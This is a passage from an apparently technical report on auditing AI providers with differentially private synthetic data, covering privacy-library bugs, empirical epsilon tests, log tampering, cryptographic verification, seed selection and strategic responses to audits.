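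Synthesizing each group separately is another way to preserve differences between groups. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) use 1% of the privacy budget to measure group sizes, then run the synthesizer on each group with the other 99%. Each person belongs to only one group, so the separate runs together use no more of the budget than a single run. If the data include the predictions as a field, even a synthesizer that measures only single fields will record each group's rate of positive predictions.

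Separate synthesis also helps when the fields have more complicated relations in one group than in another. Andrey and colleagues point out that a synthesizer limited to simple relations may describe one group well and the other badly, even without privacy noise. But each separate run uses data from fewer people, so estimates of the relations that are the same in every group become noisier, especially for small groups. The method therefore suits a few large groups better than dozens of small ones.

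The predictions added to the release also describe only one version of the model, so a new version needs a new release, which uses more of the privacy budget. They show that a disparity exists, but the auditor can study its causes only through relations that the synthesizer also preserved. If the auditor wants only the eight counts, the provider should publish them directly, because generating rows can only add error.

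The auditor also has to trust the predictions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that nothing in P2NIA proves that the released predictions came from the model, so a provider could cheat by changing them.

### Chatbots and agents

These experiments all used tables with one row per person, a yes/no prediction and two groups. Most of the tables were public records about income, crime or health, and none were logs from a chatbot or an AI agent. Google's study of Gemini conversations, described earlier, published noisy percentages rather than synthetic rows, so it doesn't show whether synthetic data preserves disparities.

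Chatbot logs would be harder to audit. The provider may have to infer a user's group from the conversation, and any mistakes would carry over into the synthetic data. A reply can also be partly helpful, which a yes/no field can't record.

Most of the fairness measures also require a true outcome. A parole model's prediction eventually proves right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's refusal was justified. Without such judgments, an auditor can compare only how often the system refuses each group. Similarly, according to Zaccour and colleagues, journalists at Lighthouse Reports who audited a decision-making algorithm compared rates of positive predictions because they had been denied the true outcomes.

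A provider could have people judge a random sample of conversations, one per user, and publish noisy confusion matrices for the sample. Zaccour and colleagues' results suggest that an epsilon of 0.05 could be enough to compare two large groups if the sample has somewhat more than 5,000 conversations. Nobody has tested whether this holds for human judgments of chatbot replies, which are less clear-cut than records of reoffending.

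Audits of agents also need to account for the order of events. An agent might delete a file only after misreading an earlier instruction, and a table that records each type of action separately would not show that connection. The provider could add a field for each sequence that auditors consider important, but the auditors would have to think of those sequences first.

Researchers could start by coding public chatbot conversations into fields, then calculate the gaps in refusal rates between many groups and check how many remain in synthetic tables generated at epsilon = 1. The test should include gaps that occur naturally in the conversations, because gaps created by relabelling users may not show how a synthesizer treats real disparities.

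## Checking a release made by the company under audit

The company under audit usually makes the synthetic data itself. It holds the logs, prepares the table and runs the synthesizer, and the auditor sees only the result. The company's privacy claim may be false, or its logs may be incomplete. The company may also have picked the settings that make it look best, or fixed only the problems it knew the auditor would measure.

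### Bugs in privacy software

A privacy claim can be false without anyone lying, because programmers easily make mistakes in software that adds noise. In February, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Several were in synthesizers or the tools around them:

| Software | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
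| Synthcity, PrivBayes | One setting reduces the noise scale to zero | The program uses exact values |
| MOSTLY AI's engine | Two noisy measurements of a column count as one | That step uses twice the reported epsilon |
| dpmm, AIM and PrivBayes | If the user doesn't list the possible values, the program reads them from the data | One person with an extreme value changes the list |
| Private-PGM, JAM | The program assumes too small a sensitivity when selecting marginals | The selection reveals more than stated |
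| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | The program measures the raw data instead of the cleaned data | One extreme record can overwhelm the noise |

They found no violations in the three versions of MST they tested, or in three of the four versions of AIM.

Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every noisy step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but forces the noisy steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything outside those steps should be identical in both runs, so any difference means private data has leaked into the rest of the code. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the declared sensitivity. When it flags a problem, the bug is real, but Cebere and colleagues stress that a clean result covers only the datasets and parts of the code tested. Auditors need access to the code to use this method, which is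 a good reason to ask for that access.

### How an attack gives a lower bound on epsilon

A privacy test attacks the program instead of inspecting its code. The tester picks two neighbouring datasets, one with a target person and one without, and runs the synthesizer many times on each. An attacker looks at each output and guesses whether the target was in the data. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the attacker's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Therefore

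ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose a provider claims epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, and the tester runs the synthesizer 5,000 times on each dataset. The attacker guesses "present" for 30% of the outputs made with the target and 5% of those made without. The ratio is 6, which suggests an epsilon of at least 1.8. To allow for chance, the tester uses the cautious ends of the 95% confidence intervals, 28.7% and 5.6%, and gets a lower bound of 1.6, so the claim of epsilon = 1 is almost certainly false.

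The number of runs limits how large an epsilon such a test can establish. With 5,000 runs on each dataset, even an attacker who never made a mistake could establish an epsilon of only about 7.2. A low result may also mean that the attack was weak. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested MST at epsilon = 4. Attackers who saw only the synthetic data established an epsilon of 0, while attackers who could also inspect the fitted model established 3.1. The paper's tests found violations in four of six implementations of private synthesizers, most often because the program learned facts such as the range of values directly from the data.

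In April 2026, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych reported in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* the first tests of these two synthesizers that came close to the theoretical limit at epsilon = 1. They used a worst-case dataset of ten identical records, with or without an eleventh that differed in every field, and fitted 10,000 models. They measured leakage by a parameter, μ, which is larger when an attacker can tell the two datasets apart more easily. The theoretical limit for μ was 0.45, and their attack established about 0.43. At a false positive rate of 5%, these values correspond to true positive rates of 11.6% and 11.2%.

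This is good evidence that the programs add the right amount of noise to their counts. But Ganev and colleagues fixed the marginals beforehand, so they did not test the step that selects them. They also used the dpmm library, whose version of AIM has the bug in the table above. Only the eleventh record contained the value 1, so the bug would have immediately revealed whether that record was in the data. Presumably they avoided this by supplying the list of possible values. A provider that used the same library without supplying a list would not have the protection they measured.

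### Tests on a single release

An auditor normally receives one release and can't rerun the synthesizer thousands of times. Google researchers published two methods in June 2026 that don't need access to the synthesizer, but both need the provider's help.

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, divide the real users at random and give only one part to the synthesizer. They then search the synthetic text for details that belong to a single real user, such as a phone number. Some matches are coincidences, which they call phantom disclosures. Matches to the held-out users show how common these are, because the synthesizer never received those users' data. In one financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal information were phantoms.

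Suppose a coin flip decided whether each user's data went into the synthesizer. At epsilon = 1, a match can raise the probability that the user was in the input from 50% to at most 73%. So among 200 matches with different users, at most 146 of those users should have been in the input on average. If 180 were, the claim that epsilon = 1 is very probably false.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) insert invented texts, called canaries, into the private data before synthesis. They then train a second language model on the synthetic text and check whether it assigns higher probability to the inserted canaries than to similar ones they left out. An auditor could write both sets and give the provider only one set. However, a provider that quietly removed the canaries would pass the test.

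Neither method can confirm that a release is private. Amin and colleagues note that their test can only reject a claim of safety, although finding few disclosures is still informative. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) warn in *Position* that simpler checks, which only measure how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, can also miss leaks. Of seven commercial tools they reviewed, they credit only DataCebo's with a quantifiable differential privacy guarantee. They add that the security certificates some vendors cite, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, cover how a company handles data, not what its synthetic records reveal.

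### Missing or altered logs

Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, so it holds for any table the provider feeds in. In the running example, 120,000 users write in a language other than English, and the system refused 6,000 of them. If the provider deletes 5,000 of those refused users before synthesis, the refusal rate in the group falls from 5% to 0.9%. The privacy proof is still valid, and the synthesizer reproduces the false 0.9% rate accurately.

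Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher can also blame any discrepancy on the noise and refuse to reveal it because doing so would undo the privacy protection.

Noise can explain only small discrepancies in directly published counts. At epsilon = 1, Laplace noise exceeds 20 users about twice in a billion releases, so it can't explain 5,000 missing refusals. Synthetic rows can be off by far more. In the earlier example with three related fields, the synthetic data lost 6,400 of the 8,400 refusals in one group because the synthesizer had measured only pairs of fields. An auditor who saw only the rows couldn't distinguish that error from deleted logs, which is another reason to ask for noisy counts as well.

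The auditor can detect missing records only with outside evidence, such as complaints or published usage figures. It could also create evidence by opening test accounts. Suppose it opens 300 with a combination of answers that almost no real user has, and the provider publishes a noisy count for that combination. The noise that hides a single user is too small to hide 300, so a count near 150 would suggest that half the accounts were missing. A count near 300 would be weaker evidence that the records are complete, because the provider might have recognized the test accounts and kept them, or removed only certain real users.

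### What cryptography can prove

An auditor can detect later changes to a provider's logs if the provider publishes a commitment when it writes them. A commitment is a code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, such as a hash of the file combined with a secret random number. If the provider publishes one for each day's log, an edited log will no longer match its code. Hashing is well established and takes little compute, so any provider could do this now.

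Trusted hardware can then show which program processed the committed logs. Commercial chips already provide the secure enclaves described earlier, and *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) applies such hardware to language models and document retrieval. This is probably the most practical option today for a large synthesizer, if both sides trust the chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust. They let a provider convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Random noise makes this harder, because a dishonest provider could pick convenient noise and then do the arithmetic correctly. *VDDP* (2025) explains that an ordinary proof is therefore not enough for a randomized algorithm with many valid outputs. Biswas and Cormode solve the problem for counts by building the noise from coin flips that both sides influence:

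1. The provider commits to the data and to a list of secret coin flips.
2. The provider and the auditor together generate an equally long list of public coin flips.
3. They combine the lists, counting a position as heads if exactly one of its two coins shows heads.
4. The provider adds the number of heads to the true count and proves that it did so.

The provider fixed its flips before seeing the public ones, so it can't steer the noise, and the auditor can't subtract the noise because it never learns the secret flips. For epsilon = 1 and the delta used earlier, the formula that Biswas and Cormode use requires about 1,600 flips. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 20 users, which is larger than the 1.4 for Laplace noise but still negligible for a count across a million users.

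Proofs for more complicated algorithms are less mature. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon and Fan, 2025) presents the first such proof for the exponential mechanism. It covers medians of up to 7,000 records and takes minutes to generate. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that common privacy mechanisms are hard to express in the arithmetic these proofs use. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes earlier systems that verify private queries and private model training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) has the two sides jointly generate the noise for training. None of these systems covers a full run of a synthesizer such as AIM on a million records.

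Cebere and colleagues add that a proof of this kind shows only that the provider ran the stated algorithm. If the algorithm's privacy analysis is wrong, the provider can still produce a valid proof.

Commitments, enclaves and proofs can't show that the logs were complete, because they all start from the data that the provider supplies. Kwon and Fan avoid this problem by having everyone in the dataset publish a commitment to their own data, and they assume that everyone does so honestly. A chatbot provider could similarly give users a receipt for each conversation, to check later against the committed log. This would expose some omissions if enough users kept their receipts, but it couldn't prove that there were none.

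### Publishing the best of 100 runs

A synthesizer gives different results with different random seeds, so a provider can mislead an auditor without altering the logs. Suppose the system refuses 5% of a group of 10,000 users, and the noise gives the synthetic rate a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The provider runs the synthesizer 100 times and publishes the run with the lowest rate, typically about 3.75%. An auditor who allows for the stated noise would then report a 95% range of 2.8% to 4.7%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. With runs selected this way, the auditor's range will miss the true rate 92% of the time.

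Selecting a run also invalidates the privacy accounting. Suppose that, in a simpler release, the provider makes 100 noisy counts of refused users, each at epsilon = 1, and publishes only the lowest. The true count is 6,001 if a particular woman is in the logs and 6,000 if she isn't. The published number is above 5,998 about 8% of the time if she is in the logs and 0.09% of the time if she isn't. By the formula for privacy tests, the release has an epsilon of at least 4.5. Adding up the 100 epsilons guarantees only that it is no more than 100.

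If the provider picks a seed that gives a favorable result, the auditor can't detect it from the published file, which is a genuine output of the synthesizer. The remedy is to leave the provider only one possible seed. The auditor shouldn't choose that seed alone, because anyone who knows the random numbers behind Laplace noise can recover the exact answer, as *Trust but Verify* (2021) points out. Instead, the provider can commit to a secret number before the auditor sends its own, and they can derive the seed from both. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses the same order in its protocol for private histograms, where a participant must prove that it has fixed its input before it receives the other side's share of the randomness.

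The provider should commit to the logs, the code and the order of the fields at the same time, much as Opoku and Banahene lock the candidate files and tolerances before an audit. Otherwise, it could reorder the fields after seeing the seed to change the noise added to each count. The provider still needs an enclave or a proof to show that it used the agreed seed. The agreement should also require the provider to report every run, including failed ones, because it could claim that the program crashed when it dislikes a result and ask for a new seed.

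### Generator cards

The provider can also influence the result by choosing which statistics to use. In the earlier example, leaving out the marginal for language, medical questions and refusals hid a refusal rate of 21% without changing any records.

*A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that each synthetic dataset come with a generator card. The card names the synthesizer and lists the statistics it may use, with their values in the real data. The analyst and the data holder agree on the list before the synthesizer has access to the data.

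To test whether a synthesizer uses only the statistics listed on its card, an auditor can build two datasets that agree on all of those statistics but otherwise differ as much as possible. The auditor runs the synthesizer several times on each dataset and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the synthesizer must be using something the card doesn't list. The test was tried on about 570,000 British census records, with versions of two synthesizers that either followed their cards or used an extra, unlisted marginal. It flagged every version that used the extra marginal, with p-values below 10^-32, and none that followed its card.

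Houssiau and colleagues designed the test for data holders who worry that a synthesizer reveals too much, but an auditor also needs to know whether it left out a statistic listed on the card. A program that ignored the logs and printed random rows would pass, because its output would be the same for both datasets. The test also relies on the card giving the true values. An auditor can partly address these problems by running the provider's synthesizer on public data and checking whether it reproduces each listed statistic.

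MST and AIM do not fit this scheme because they choose their marginals using the data. A provider using either one could publish the candidate marginals before the run and the selected ones afterwards.

### Fixing only what the auditor can see

Even with complete logs and a synthesizer that is run honestly, a provider that knows what the auditor will measure can concentrate its repairs on those areas. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game between an auditor and a developer.

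The auditor moves first. It divides a fixed privacy budget among several harm statistics, such as false positive rates for different groups, and announces how much effort it will put into following up each one. Each statistic then has an observability score between 0 and 1, which is the share of follow-up effort multiplied by a measure of how informative the noisy statistic is. The developer sees this plan and decides how much to spend on reducing each harm. It tries to minimize

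sum of (observability × remaining harm) + cost of repairs.

The auditor wants to minimize the harm that is hard to observe:

sum of (importance × (1 − observability) × remaining harm).

Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's best response can make this second sum worse. Their theorem covers two harms of equal size with equal repair costs, and a developer that spends its whole repair budget. It also requires importance × (1 − observability) to be at least as large for the less observable harm as for the other. Suppose both harms start at 10 units and are equally important, with observability scores of 0.5 and 0.1. With a repair budget of 1 in their formulas, the developer could cut each harm to 3.7 units. It does better for itself by cutting the more observable harm to 2.7 and the other only to 5.8. Total harm is then 8.5 units instead of 7.4, and the auditor's sum rises from 5.2 to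 6.5.

The theorem does not extend to every case. If the less observable harms are also less important, the developer's response can help the auditor.

Dividing the privacy budget and follow-up effort in proportion to the size of each harm is not always optimal. In Burnat and Davidson's counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, so this rule assigns each epsilon = 1 and half the follow-up effort. But the same noise obscures one statistic more than the other, and their informativeness scores are 0.86 and 0.63. Moving some of the privacy budget to the more obscured statistic reduces the auditor's sum.

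They also propose an algorithm for finding better plans. Except at the tightest privacy budget, it lowered the auditor's sum by 5–14% compared with an equal split when all harms were equally important, and by 20–44% when they were not. These tests were simulations in which the developer followed the model's formulas, so they are not evidence of how real companies respond. The model also assumes that the developer can't interfere with the release, so it leaves out some of the ways a provider that runs its own synthesizer could mislead the auditor.

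An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for logs from a period that ended before the provider learned what the audit would measure, because the provider can't go back and treat those users differently. In repeated audits, a broad list of statistics makes a harm harder to hide.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor who receives a release can make the following checks, and should report any that the provider did not allow.

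| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The stated epsilon, recalculated from the noise scale and the number of measurements | The result is larger, or the provider doesn't give the noise scale |
| The name and version of the software, and its known bugs | Nobody outside the company has tested the code |
| The attacker's access and the number of runs in any privacy test | The provider offers only similarity scores or security certificates |
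| The dates of the commitments to the logs | The provider made them after it learned of the audit |
| Totals, compared with outside figures and the auditor's own test accounts | The difference is larger than the stated noise can explain |
| Every statistic on the agreed list, recalculated from the synthetic rows and compared with the noisy counts | A statistic is missing, or the two versions clearly disagree |
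| The origin of the random seed and the record of all runs | The provider chose the seed alone or can't account for every run |
| The period that the logs cover | It began after the provider knew what the auditor would measure |
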